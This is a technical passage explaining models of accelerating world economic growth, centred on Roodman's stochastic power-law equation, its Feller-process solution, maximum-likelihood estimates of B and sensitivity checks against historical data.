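Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. Technology and population also raise each other in Lee's model, but Lee relied partly on the economist Ester Boserup's idea that people adopt new methods when their population grows too large for the old ones. Kremer objected that incomes and the pace of invention have risen together, whereas Boserup's idea implies that higher incomes should have reduced the pressure to invent.

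Lee's model has a different mathematical form as well. With a single variable, it would be

growth rate = B·ln y + δ

where ln y is the natural logarithm of output and δ is a constant. Each doubling of output adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate. Under the power law, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. In Lee's form the logarithm of output grows exponentially, so output itself is an exponential of an exponential. It grows ever faster, but it is finite on every date.

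The two forms can produce similar paths for a long time. Suppose an economy of size 100 starts out growing at 3% a year, with the same initial acceleration under both forms, and B = 0.5 in the power law. After 30 years it reaches 312 under Lee's form and 331 under the power law. After 60 years it reaches about 1,850 and 10,000, respectively. By year 67 it has become infinite under the power law, while under Lee's form it is about 3,100 and growing at 8% a year.

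Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for telling such cases apart. If output y rises by f(y) a year, a small increase dy takes dy/f(y) years. The curve explodes if these times, added up from the present level of output to infinity, have a finite total. The total is finite when f(y) is y^(1+B) for any positive B, but infinite when f(y) is y·ln y, a simple case of Lee's form. Evidence that growth has accelerated therefore does not establish that it will explode, because that depends on the exact shape of the equation.

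Ord also shows that a fixed delay in the feedback rules out an explosion, because output can pass through the loop only a finite number of times before any given date. By that reasoning, if the loop depends on children growing up to become inventors, output could accelerate without ever reaching infinity. Users of the power law can accept this and still regard the law as a good approximation over the range of the data.

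Over that range, the one-variable version of Lee's form fits the record poorly. World output doubled about fifteen and a half times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, while annual growth rose from almost zero to about 3%. If every doubling had added the same amount to the growth rate, growth would have been near 1.5% halfway through the doublings, when output was about $340 billion. The world passed that level of output between 1500 and 1820, when growth averaged 0.3%. Lee's full model is more flexible in fitting the record because it tracks population and technology separately.

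### Many inputs that feed on output

Kremer could reduce his model to one variable because he held income per person constant. For world output, Roodman begins with a model that lets several inputs change. It combines technology, physical capital, population and human capital, meaning people's skills and education. Natural resources stay fixed. Each input yᵢ follows the same equation:

dyᵢ/dt = sᵢ·A^φᵢ·Y + δᵢ·yᵢ

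Society devotes a share sᵢ of output Y to building up the input. This investment goes into machines and buildings for capital, and into the food and care that create and sustain life for population. The second term, with a negative δᵢ, accounts for wear, death and forgetting. The exponent φᵢ determines how the level of technology affects the productivity of investment. In Roodman's illustrative version, φᵢ is −0.5 for technology, because each advance makes the next one harder. It is slightly negative for population and slightly positive for human capital, to reflect the tendency of parents in advanced economies to have fewer children and educate them more.

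Output equals technology multiplied by capital, population and human capital, each raised to the power 0.3. Doubling all four inputs therefore multiplies output by about 3.7. This makes growth accelerate, even if no input is explosive on its own. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* found much the same in an earlier model that coupled population, capital, research and technology.

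### Why steady growth needs a coincidence

Suppose output in this economy grows at a steady 3%. Investment in capital then grows at 3%, and so, eventually, does the stock of capital. Spending on technology also grows at 3%, but because advances get harder, technology can keep up a steady pace of only 2%. The same reasoning gives 2.8% for population and 3.2% for human capital. Output growth is the growth of technology plus 0.3 times the growth of each other input:

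2% + 0.3 × (3% + 2.8% + 3.2%) = 4.7%

Inputs that grow just fast enough to keep pace with 3% growth in output would therefore make output grow at 4.7%. The same contradiction arises at any other positive rate, so steady growth is impossible. Growth either accelerates or, if the economy starts too small to outpace depreciation, dies away.

Growth holds steady only if φ for technology is exactly −9, in which case technology grows at 0.3% and the total comes to 3%. Above −9 growth tends to accelerate, and below it growth tends to fade. Economists call this a knife-edge case because even a slight change in the parameter ends the steady growth. Roodman adapted a method that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues use to measure how much harder new ideas have become to find, and got a value of about −3 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. That value implies a severe penalty, but it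 is still high enough that growth would tend to accelerate.

The standard growth model of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan avoids the problem by making technology grow at a constant rate that the modeller chooses. Capital growth then converges to a matching rate, and the whole economy grows steadily. The model cannot explain this steady growth because it follows from the assumption about technology.

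However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that explosive models are also sensitive to a threshold, since even slightly diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to ordinary rates. In Roodman's own framework, setting φ to −3 gives a total of 3.45% in the example, not far above 3%. If population also stops responding to output, the total drops to about 2.6% and growth slows. The demographic transition could therefore be enough to move the economy across the threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same transition to reconcile ancient acceleration with recent steadiness.

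Ord questions whether steady growth is a knife-edge case. Steady growth looks like an extraordinary coincidence if one assumes that growth follows a power law and that the exponent was drawn at random. With less confidence in the power law, it is harder to say how surprising steady growth should be. Two centuries of steady growth in the leading economies are also evidence that Roodman's equations leave something out.

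### From several inputs to one variable

Roodman's equations have no general solution, and historical data are too sparse to estimate all their parameters. He therefore uses one variable, and he justifies this partly by how the larger system behaves as it explodes.

The inputs all draw on the same output, so when one reaches infinity, the others must explode or collapse at the same moment. As that moment approaches, growth rates climb so high that depreciation of 2% or 3% a year becomes negligible. The growth rates of the expanding inputs approach fixed ratios, so each input becomes a fixed power of output. Substituting these powers into the equations leaves output as the only variable, with a growth rate proportional to Y^B.

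Under some further simplifying assumptions, this link translates the historical estimate of B = 0.55 into a φ for technology of about +0.2, so each advance makes the next slightly easier. The American research figures gave a φ of −3. Either the long-run data exaggerate the feedback, or research has become much harder than it was for most of history, or the simplifications are too crude for the comparison.

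The main objection is that the reduction to one variable holds only near an explosion, and most of the record is far from one. In the ancient world, growth was a few hundredths of a percent a year, and depreciation cancelled nearly all investment, so a modeller cannot ignore depreciation. Income per person barely changed, and the usual Malthusian explanation for this needs at least two variables, technology and population. Roodman acknowledges that a single variable may fail to reproduce both the long stagnation and the take-off.

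The early population figures give this objection some support. In Kremer's series, population rose from 7 million to 50 million between 4000 and 1000 BCE, but the growth rate fell slightly each millennium, from 0.069% a year to 0.066% and then 0.062%. If B were 1, the rate should have roughly quadrupled. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* finds that an ordinary exponential curve, doubling about every 1,900 years, describes population from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. These figures are largely guesswork and can't show that B was zero in that era, but they do mean that the case for one accelerating equation rests mostly on later data.

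Roodman ran the many-input model twice with the same initial population, but with 0.3% more technology, capital and human capital in one run. The slightly poorer economy fell into a poverty trap, while the other stagnated for a very long time and then grew explosively. Two economies with almost the same output can thus have entirely different futures, because the mix of inputs matters as well as their combined product. A one-variable equation cannot represent that mix. Roodman compensates by adding random shocks, which let economies of the same size take off at different times.

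## Adding random shocks to the trend

The easiest way to add randomness to a growth curve is to assume that each observation differs from the curve by a random amount. Von Foerster and his colleagues did this for population, and several later authors did it for output. They solved the growth equation to get population or output as a function of time, then fitted that curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data.

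Shocks have no lasting effect in such a model. Predicted output in 1400 depends only on the date, so it is the same whether or not a plague struck in 1350. But a plague leaves fewer people to work, invest and invent, so its effects should last.

Kremer avoided this problem by predicting growth over each interval from the population at its start, so a plague that lowers one observation also lowers the prediction for the next. But he still attached a simple random error to each interval, and Roodman objects that such errors are inconsistent across intervals of different lengths.

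### Why the errors do not add up

Nearly all the intervals between observations in Kremer's data are multiples of five years, so Roodman takes five years as the basic step. Growth over each step is the trend rate for an economy of that starting size plus a random error, which averages zero and has the same typical size in every period. Applying the rule twice gives growth over ten years.

Suppose an economy of size 100 has trend growth of 10% over five years, and the trend rate rises in proportion to size (B = 1). The error in each five-year period is either +10 or −10 percentage points.

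| Errors in the two periods | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 122.1 |
| +10, then +10 | 120 | 146.4 |
| +10, then −10 | 120 | 122.4 |
| −10, then +10 | 100 | 120.0 |
| −10, then −10 | 100 | 100.0 |

Good luck followed by bad leaves the economy larger than the reverse, because the early gain raises trend growth in the second period to 12%. If trend growth were always 10%, both orders would give 120. The ten-year error is therefore more than the sum of two five-year errors. It depends on the size of the economy and is lopsided, since the best outcome is 24.3 above the path without shocks and the worst is 22.1 below it. The distortion increases with the number of steps.

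Least squares assumes the same kind of error for a ten-year gap between observations as for a five-year gap. Kremer's data include a gap of 700,000 years. He gave longer gaps more weight, which accounts for errors averaging out over time but not for their effect on later growth. Equal gaps would not solve the problem either, because a model that is right for ten-year steps would conflict with the same model applied to five-year steps.

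Kremer's results change with the spacing of the observations. In his full sample, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth, compared with 1.11 points when only eleven evenly spaced observations are used. The smaller sample leaves out most of the data, so the spacing may not explain the whole difference.

Roodman measured the practical effect of the inconsistency by simulation. He generated 10,000 artificial histories from his own stochastic model, with a true B of 0.552, and sampled each at 36 dates spaced like the real ones. He then estimated B from each history by least squares and by a method based on the stochastic model. The least-squares estimates were too high by only 0.019 on average, but their standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) was 0.136, compared with 0.05 for the other method. He acknowledges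 that the comparison favored the second method because his own model had produced the data. He also discarded histories that ended lower than they began, since both methods tended to fail on them. The result suggests that least squares makes estimates of B much less precise but does not bias them badly.

### Randomness at every moment

A consistent model needs shocks that follow the same rule over a day, a decade or a millennium. Roodman uses the Wiener process, written W, a continuous path that moves at random at every instant. Its change over any period follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance, or squared standard deviation, equal to the number of years. The standard deviation is therefore 1 after one year and 10 after a hundred. Changes over separate periods are independent, so their variances add, and the sum of a hundred yearly changes has the same distribution as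 one change over a century.

The full equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in output over a very short time dt, and dW is the change in the Wiener process over the same time. The part multiplied by dt is the drift, or predictable growth, which combines the accelerating trend, s·Y^(1+B), with a constant percentage gain or loss, δ, that represents depreciation when it is negative. The part multiplied by dW is the diffusion, or random growth, and σ sets its overall strength. The square root simplifies to Y^(1+B/2).

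Dividing by Y turns the equation into one for the growth rate. Average growth is s·Y^B + δ a year, and the standard deviation of growth over one year is about σ·Y^(B/2). Both rise with the size of the economy if B is positive. If B is zero, both are constant, and the equation becomes geometric Brownian motion, which financial economists use to model share prices. Roodman borrowed from this branch of finance, particularly from the economist John Cox.

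To simulate a history, a computer starts with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and moves forward in short steps, such as a tenth of a year. At each step it calculates the drift and diffusion for the current level of output, draws a random number for dW, and adds the resulting change to output.

Roodman's preferred estimates give the following growth rates. The last column shows how long trend growth takes to equal the typical net effect of the shocks, if the trend and the shocks stay at their initial strength.

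| Year | GWP (billion 1990 $) | Average growth per year in the model | Standard deviation of yearly growth | Years for the trend to match the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.016% | 0.5% | 1,100 |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.16% | 1.5% | 90 |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56% | 2.8% | 25 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 9 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | 10% | 2 |

Trend growth accumulates in proportion to time, while the net effect of independent shocks grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The trend therefore eventually outweighs the shocks, but for an economy as small as that of 10,000 BCE this takes about a thousand years.

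### The substitution that makes the equation solvable

Most equations of this type have no exact solution. Roodman solves his with the substitution X = Y^(−B), the same power of output that solved the equation without shocks. X reaches zero when output becomes infinite.

Shocks complicate the substitution. Suppose B = 1, so that X = 1/Y. If output is certain to be 100, X is 0.0100. If output is equally likely to be 80 or 120, its average is still 100, but the average of X rises to 0.0104. The average rises because the graph of 1/Y is curved, so a fall in output raises X by more than an equal rise in output lowers it.

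The mathematician Kiyosi Itô worked out how to include this effect at every instant. For a function f(Y), here Y^(−B), his rule is

dX = f′(Y)·dY + ½·f″(Y)·(dY)², where (dW)² = dt

The first term is ordinary calculus, and the second is the Itô correction. Ordinary calculus drops the squared term because the square of a tiny smooth change is negligible. The squares of random changes, however, add up to a definite amount over time. In this model the correction raises X by ½·σ²·B·(B+1) a year, whatever the level of output. The equation becomes

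dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

with a = ½·σ²·B², b = −B·δ and c = −B·s + ½·σ²·B·(B+1).

Without shocks, c would be −B·s, the steady pull of X towards zero. Shocks add a correction that, with Roodman's preferred estimates, cancels about 11% of that pull. The correction lengthens the time an economy of 2019's size would take to explode from about 25 years to about 28, which gives the median date of 2047. It also explains most of the difference between the 7.1% average growth in the table and the rate of about 6.5% that a smooth curve would need to explode in 2047.

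X follows the Feller process, which the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951. Economists know it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model of interest rates. In that model, c is positive and b is negative, so low interest rates tend to rise and high ones tend to fall. Roodman's estimates have the opposite signs. The negative c pulls X towards zero, where output is infinite, while the positive b pushes a large X still higher, so a very small economy tends to shrink.

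The substitution is useful because the Feller process has an exact formula for the probability of every value of X at any later date. The formula is an infinite sum, but a computer can usually add up enough terms quickly. Roodman converts the result back into probabilities for output, so he can calculate the probability of output of $2.0 billion in 5000 BCE, given $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, without simulating the five thousand years between. The same formula works for the nine years from 2010 to 2019.

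The link to Feller's process also establishes that the stochastic equation has exactly one solution. The usual proofs don't cover growth terms as steep as Y^(1+B), but mathematicians have proved the result separately for the Feller process.

To get the Feller process, Roodman gives up any choice about how shocks vary with the size of the economy. The substitution leads to that process only if the same B appears in the drift and the diffusion. He warns that this inflexibility may make the model overestimate or underestimate the randomness in economic history.

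### What happens when output reaches infinity

The random term in the equation for X contains √X, so the shocks shrink to zero as X approaches zero. At zero, only the constant c can move X. The equation does not always determine what happens next, so the modeller may have to add a rule.

If the boundary is absorbing, a path that reaches zero stays there, and output is infinite from then on. The model then gives explosion a positive probability. If the boundary is reflecting, the path leaves zero at once and output becomes finite again, so an explosion cannot last. This assumes B is positive. If B is negative, X = 0 means zero output, so absorption represents permanent collapse and reflection represents recovery.

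The value of c determines which rules make sense. If c is zero or negative, nothing pushes the path away from zero, and only absorption is plausible. If c is positive but smaller than a, either rule can work. If c is at least as large as a, the upward push keeps the path from ever reaching zero, so output never explodes.

The condition for ruling out explosion simplifies to σ² ≥ 2s. This condition arises because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. An economy that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up 1% smaller. In the model, this effect lowers typical growth by about ½·σ²·Y^B a year, while the feedback from output to growth adds s·Y^B. When σ² is at least 2s, the reduction is at least as large as the feedback at every level of output. Strong enough shocks can therefore prevent an explosion even though average growth accelerates.

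Roodman's estimates are far from that case, because σ² would have to be about 14 times as large. His c is negative and about 23 times the size of a, so the boundary is absorbing.

Mathematicians have also studied rules between absorption and reflection, such as the elastic boundary described in *Reflected Elastic Diffusions* (2026). At a sticky boundary, a path returns to zero so often that the total time it spends there is more than zero. Roodman worked out the sticky version of the Feller process with the mathematician Goran Peskir, and *Sticky CIR process with potential* (2026) extends their approach to a related process. In a growth model, a sticky boundary would allow output to be infinite for a while and then return to normal. This is possible only when c lies between zero and a, so it does not apply to Roodman's estimates for world output.

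### Many histories from one starting point

Simulated histories that start from the same output can differ widely. Roodman thinks of the downturns in his simulated paths as "statistical Black Deaths". With his preferred estimates held fixed, the exact formula implies that about a tenth of histories starting in 10,000 BCE explode before roughly 1300 BCE, and another tenth explode after about 5700 CE or never do. The median explosion date is 1527. Chance alone therefore spreads the middle 80% of explosion dates over some seven thousand years.

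The distribution of output is lopsided because good luck compounds, whereas an unlucky economy grows more slowly, which limits how quickly it falls behind the rest. This gives the distribution a fat upper tail, so extremely high values are much more likely than under a bell curve.

In this model, average output across all possible histories is infinite at every date after the start, because output has already become infinite in some histories, however few. Modellers therefore describe the results with medians and percentiles.

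A different growth model behaves similarly when it includes shocks. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reports simulated explosions after about 26, 85 and 180 periods, and some runs with no explosion. It concludes that the accelerating stage has no single typical growth path, and that large fluctuations may prevent an explosion within a reasonable time. This agrees with the condition on σ² above.

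Shocks also create a chance of permanent decline if δ is negative, because depreciation then exceeds new growth in any economy below a certain size. Without shocks, an economy that starts above this threshold always grows and one that starts below it always shrinks. With shocks, either outcome is possible from any starting point, because a series of shocks can push a growing economy below the threshold or a shrinking one above it.

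Roodman's preferred estimates put the threshold at $69 million, the output of about 170,000 people at subsistence. The world economy of 10,000 BCE was 23 times that size, so its chance of permanent decline was well under one in a million. But when he fits the model to data from 1 million BCE onward, 98% of histories starting then end in permanent decline. The $69 million estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error about six times as large as the estimate. The data do not rule out a δ of zero or more, in which case every history would eventually explode, however badly it began.

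### Are the shocks the right size?

Because Roodman chose the form of the shocks to make the equation solvable, their size needs a separate check against the historical record. In the model, the standard deviation of yearly growth is σ·Y^(B/2), or 0.00457·Y^0.276 with output in billions of dollars. This standard deviation rises from 0.5% in 10,000 BCE to 10% in 2019.

World growth has been much steadier than that. Between 1951 and 2019, yearly growth in Roodman's own output series averaged 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. It ranged from −0.7% in 2009 to 7.3% in 1964. The next table also compares growth over longer periods, for which the model predicts less variation because independent shocks partly cancel.

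| Growth rates compared | Standard deviation in the model (points per year) | Standard deviation in Roodman's series (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over single centuries, 500–1500 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Averages over single decades, 1950–2019 | 1.5 to 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Single years, 1951–2019 | 4.9 to 10 | 1.4 |

The model's shocks are about the right size for the Middle Ages, although rounding and guesswork in the population data make that a weak test. They are several times too large for the modern economy. With the model's average growth and shocks, world output would have shrunk in about 20 of the 69 years after 1950, but it shrank only once in the actual series.

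In the model, volatility also doubles over those years. In Roodman's series it barely changed, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points in 1951–1973 and 1.3 points in 2000–2019. A larger economy plausibly should not become more volatile in percentage terms, since it contains more regions and industries, and a drought or a strike in one of them affects a smaller share of the total.

Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of data. The preferred estimates use only one observation per decade after 1950, so they leave out most of the steadiness from year to year. Roodman also fitted the model to yearly data for that period. Those estimates imply a standard deviation of 2.6% in 1950 and 4.6% in 2019, which is closer to the record but still two to three times too high.

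The model's excess volatility makes the slow growth of recent decades look unremarkable. Growth in 2019 was 2.9%, about four points below the model's average for an economy of that size. That shortfall is ordinary with the model's standard deviation of 10%, but with the actual standard deviation of 1.4 points it would be about three standard deviations, which should happen by chance roughly once in several hundred years.

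Errors in the historical data may have made the estimated shocks larger. If a historian underestimates population in the year 1000, growth appears too slow before that date and too fast after it, even if true growth was smooth. Kremer pointed out that such errors also make small populations appear to grow unusually fast, which hides some of the acceleration. Roodman gives early observations less weight, but his equation has no separate term for measurement error, so any remaining error is counted as real shocks.

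The assumption that shocks are independent from moment to moment probably also contributes. Independent shocks largely cancel over time, so they have to be very large to produce a century of unusually fast or slow growth. Shifting average growth over a century by one percentage point takes a yearly standard deviation of about 10%. Shocks that lasted for decades could have the same effect with much smaller swings from year to year.

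## Estimating the parameters from sparse and uneven data

The stochastic equation has four parameters: B and s for the accelerating trend, δ for the constant gain or loss, and σ for the strength of the shocks. Roodman estimates all four by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded history most probable.

### Multiplying the probabilities

The calculation begins with trial values for the four parameters. Given output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, the exact formula for the Feller process gives the probability of the $2.0 billion recorded for 5000 BCE. Given $2.0 billion in 5000 BCE, it gives the probability of the $2.9 billion recorded for 4000 BCE, and so on up to 2019. The preferred series has 36 observations, so there are 35 such probabilities, and their product is the likelihood of the whole history under the trial values. A computer then adjusts the parameters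 to make this likelihood as large as possible.

Output varies continuously, so the probability that it is exactly $2.0 billion is zero. The formula gives a probability density, which measures how probable values close to $2.0 billion are. Programs add the logarithms of the densities instead of multiplying the densities themselves, because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The same parameter values maximize both the sum and the product.

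Each probability depends only on the previous observation because the model has the Markov property, meaning that the future depends only on the present level of output. In the model, an economy that reached $100 billion after a century of decline has the same prospects as one that reached it after a century of growth.

For some steps, the computer has to add up a few million terms of the formula's infinite sum. Roodman also fits the model under both rules for what happens at infinite output, absorption and reflection, and keeps the one with the higher likelihood, which is absorption for every series he tries.

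### Gaps of 5,000 years and of nine

The length of the gap is one of the inputs to the formula, so long and short gaps can sit in the same sample. With Roodman's preferred estimates, the first and last steps look like this:

| Step | Years | Median output in the model | Range of the middle two-thirds of outcomes | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 5,000 | $4 billion | $2.4 to $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
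| 2010 to 2019 | 9 | $95 trillion | $68 to $138 trillion | $73.6 trillion |

The top of the range is about three times the bottom for the 5,000-year step and twice the bottom for the nine-year step. Shocks in the model are so much stronger in a large economy that nine modern years produce almost as much uncertainty as 5,000 prehistoric ones. The formula accounts for this, so the modeller does not need to adjust for the uneven spacing.

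In principle, the same applies to gaps of one year. Yearly figures exist from 1950 onward, and using all of them raises the number of steps from 35 to 97, of which 69 fall after 1950. If the equation is right, this does not give the postwar era too much influence, because the probability of each step reflects how much information that step contains.

But Roodman suspects that the Markov property fails over short periods, because world output may return to a trend after a recession or boom. In 2009 it fell by 0.7%, and in 2010 it grew by 5.8% as economies recovered. Growth is then faster when output is low than when it is high, which is the opposite of a scale effect. Yearly data exist only for the modern economy, which is large, so he expects these returns to trend to bias the estimate of B downward. He therefore prefers to use only every tenth year after 1950, plus 2019.

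His yearly series gives this explanation little support. Growth in one year correlated with growth in the next at about +0.3 between 1951 and 2019, and still at about +0.2 after 1973. If output had usually returned to a trend within a year or so, the correlation would be negative.

Another possible explanation is that B also determines how quickly the shocks grow with the size of the economy. Yearly data show that modern growth is steady, and a lower B fits that steadiness better. If this is the main reason for the lower estimates, the yearly data contain real information that data at ten-year intervals leave out. They would still not isolate how trend growth rises with size, because B has to fit both the trend and the shocks.

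### Giving uncertain observations less weight

Before adding up the logarithms, Roodman multiplies each one by a weight,

weight = 1/(1 + 2h²)

where h is the error band from the HYDE population database, written as a fraction.

| Date | Error band h | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 1000 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 1700 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 1900 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 2000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

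He calls the reasoning behind the formula rough. If two successive output figures have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of h times output, Y, the measured change between them has a variance of about 2h²Y² on top of the variance V produced by real shocks. This makes a surprising change weaker evidence against the trial parameters, by a factor of 1/(1 + 2h²Y²/V). Setting V equal to Y² gives the formula for the weights.

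That last step favors medieval data. Under his preferred estimates, a century's shocks typically change medieval output by 16% to 20%, so V is only about a thirtieth of Y². Using that figure would cut the weight for the year 1000 from 0.71 to about 0.07. However, successive population estimates often come from the same book and are wrong in the same direction. Such errors partly cancel in growth calculations, which is a reason to use a weight above 0.07.

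The weights allow for poor measurement but not for changes in how growth works. Davidson thinks recent data should count for more even if the ancient figures were perfectly accurate, because recent data are more relevant to the coming decades.

### Testing the method on invented histories

The 10,000 simulated histories Roodman used to compare the two methods also show how well maximum likelihood can recover the true B of 0.552 from only 36 observations. He kept the relative spacing of the observations in the real data, so if a simulated economy reached $100 trillion in half the time the real series covers, he halved all the gaps between observations.

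Maximum likelihood converged in 97.1% of cases, and its estimates were too low by only 0.0008 on average. Their standard deviation was 0.05, so about two-thirds of them would fall between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.44 to 0.71 for least squares.

The spread of 0.05 also agrees with the standard error of 0.049 that he reports for the real data. A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary if history were rerun under the same rules, which is effectively what the simulation did.

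However, the test assumes that the model is true. It also gave both methods accurate output figures, without the rounding, guesswork and interpolation in the real series. It therefore shows that 36 observations are enough to estimate B if the equation holds and the data are good.

### Four estimates for world output

Roodman fits the model to four versions of the output series. Two include population figures going back to 1 million BCE, and two start in 10,000 BCE.

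| Start of series | Data after 1950 | Steps | B | Standard error | Average growth implied at 2019's output | Test statistic against exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 100 | 0.518 | 0.028 | 4.9% | 39.5 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 38 | 0.630 | 0.041 | 8.5% | 62.9 |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 97 | 0.429 | 0.042 | 4.4% | 57.9 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 35 | 0.552 | 0.049 | 7.1% | 61.7 |

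All four values of B are far above zero, but they differ by more than their standard errors would suggest. The highest exceeds the lowest by 0.2, or four to five standard errors, even though the samples share most of their historical observations. A standard error measures only the uncertainty for a given sample and equation, not the uncertainty in choosing them.

A higher B usually comes with a lower s, so the fits agree more closely on the middle of the record than on its end. The two fits that start in 10,000 BCE imply the same growth rate, about 0.8% a year, for an economy of roughly $1.5 trillion, a size the world reached in the late nineteenth century. For an economy of 2019's size, they imply 4.4% and 7.1%, compared with actual growth of 2.9% that year.

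The estimates also differ on whether research gets harder. Under the simplifying assumptions that link B to the returns to research, the estimated exponent φ for technology ranges from −0.31 (each advance makes the next one harder) to +0.47 (each makes the next one easier).

The estimates of δ are even less certain. In the longest series with yearly data, the economy's productive capacity depreciates by 0.004% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 17,500 years. No building or machine lasts that long, and skills disappear with the people who have them. Roodman suggests that such a low rate makes sense if the capacity that matters over the long run consists of ideas. Starting the yearly series in 10,000 BCE instead gives a rate about ten times as high. In the preferred fit, the standard error is almost four times the estimate.

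Roodman mildly prefers the last fit in the table, with B = 0.552. Apart from the possible problems with yearly data, he thinks the development of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago changed how growth worked, because people could share inventions much more widely. One equation with fixed parameters is unlikely to describe growth both before and after that change. He also considers the population figures before 10,000 BCE especially conjectural.

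Davidson could also use the language argument to keep the population estimate for 25,000 BCE, so it does not single out 10,000 BCE. His additional reason for the later date is that people could not accumulate much capital until they settled in one place, around the beginning of farming.

### Rejecting constant exponential growth

The last column of the table comes from a likelihood-ratio test. Roodman refits the model with s set to zero, which removes the accelerating term. Average growth is then the same at every level of output, although the shocks may still vary with output. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. If average growth were constant, the statistic would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty.

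The likelihood-ratio statistic for the preferred sample is 61.7, which means that, with the weights applied, the recorded history is about 25 trillion times as probable under the accelerating model as under constant average growth.

However, doubling times fell from thousands of years to about twenty, so almost any model in which growth rises would do better than one with constant average growth. Growth could rise in a few abrupt steps, as in Hanson's exponential eras, or accelerate without ever reaching infinity, as in Lee's model. The test does not compare the equation with either of these, so it gives strong evidence that growth accelerated but almost none that it followed a power law.

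### Population and income per person

Roodman also fits the equation to three other series, all starting in 10,000 BCE and using data for every ten years after 1950.

| Series | Steps | B | Standard error | Test statistic against exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 35 | 0.552 | 0.049 | 61.7 |
| World population | 37 | 0.558 | 0.068 | 41.6 |
| World income per person | 35 | 1.699 | 0.335 | 44.0 |
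| French income per person | 21 | 0.945 | 0.262 | 5.8 |

The estimate of B for population is almost the same as for output, as expected, since most early growth in output was growth in population. But 0.558 is only about half of what earlier researchers found for population. Kremer's weighted least-squares estimate with data up to 1990 was 1.03. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits curves to data from 1 to 1973 CE and finds that a simple hyperbola, which corresponds to B = 1, describes population best. For output, a steeper curve fits better. It corresponds to B = 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate.

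Some of the disagreement about population probably arises because the data series end in different years. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. A series that ends in 1973 misses almost all of that slowdown, whereas Roodman's runs to 2019. The methods and starting dates also differ, so the slowdown may not explain the whole gap.

Roodman cares most about whether B is above zero, since any positive value implies an eventual explosion. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is exactly 1. Roodman's estimate of B for output is nine standard errors below 1 and eleven above zero, so he could agree that growth was not proportional to output and still conclude that it was accelerating towards infinity.

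The fits to income per person are poor, partly because the equation does not suit a ratio. Society can invest some of its output in machines, research or raising children, which later increase output. Income per person is output divided by population, and this investment changes both. An equation that predicts income per person only from its own past values leaves out the interaction between output and population.

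Income per person also changed very little for thousands of years and then rose steeply within two centuries. A high B can produce such a sharp turn, but the equation does not reliably keep the economy stagnant long enough beforehand. In both fits, more than half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE explode by 6600 BCE.

The data also provide less information than the number of steps suggests. Most world income figures before 1500 come from interpolation. The French series begins with world figures for 10,000 and 5,000 BCE, so its first two observations contain no information about France.

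Despite these problems, the fit for world income per person easily passes the test against exponential growth, with a statistic of 44.0. A model can therefore pass this test by a wide margin even when its typical explosion comes thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

### How much the choices matter

To test whether errors in the ancient data could change the result, Roodman shifted the whole series by its error bands, multiplying every output figure by e^(−h) in one run and by e^h in another. This lowered output in 10,000 BCE from $1.6 billion to $0.6 billion in the first run and raised it to $4.3 billion in the second, but barely changed modern figures.

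Lowering the early figures reduces B to 0.492, because the economy then has to grow faster before 1900 to reach its modern size, so early and modern growth differ less. Raising them increases B to 0.616. Each change is slightly larger than one standard error but moves the median explosion date by only three or four years.

This check moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it does not test for an error in a single figure, such as the population estimate for the year 1. An error of that kind could make the pre-industrial data appear to accelerate steadily.

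This checklist shows how B changes with the main choices of data. Each row changes one choice, starting from the preferred fit unless noted.

| Choice | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|
| Use yearly data after 1950 | 0.552 | 0.429 |
| Start in 1 million BCE | 0.552 | 0.630 |
| End in 2000 instead of 2019 | 0.552 | 0.595 |
| Use DeLong's output series, with both series ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 0.517 |
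| Lower all figures by their error bands | 0.552 | 0.492 |
| Raise all figures by their error bands | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| Use population instead of output | 0.552 | 0.558 |
| Use world income per person instead of output | 0.552 | 1.699 |

The observations for 2010 and 2019 account for only two of the 35 steps, but including them lowers B by almost one standard error. Growth over those years was well below what the equation implies for such a large economy.

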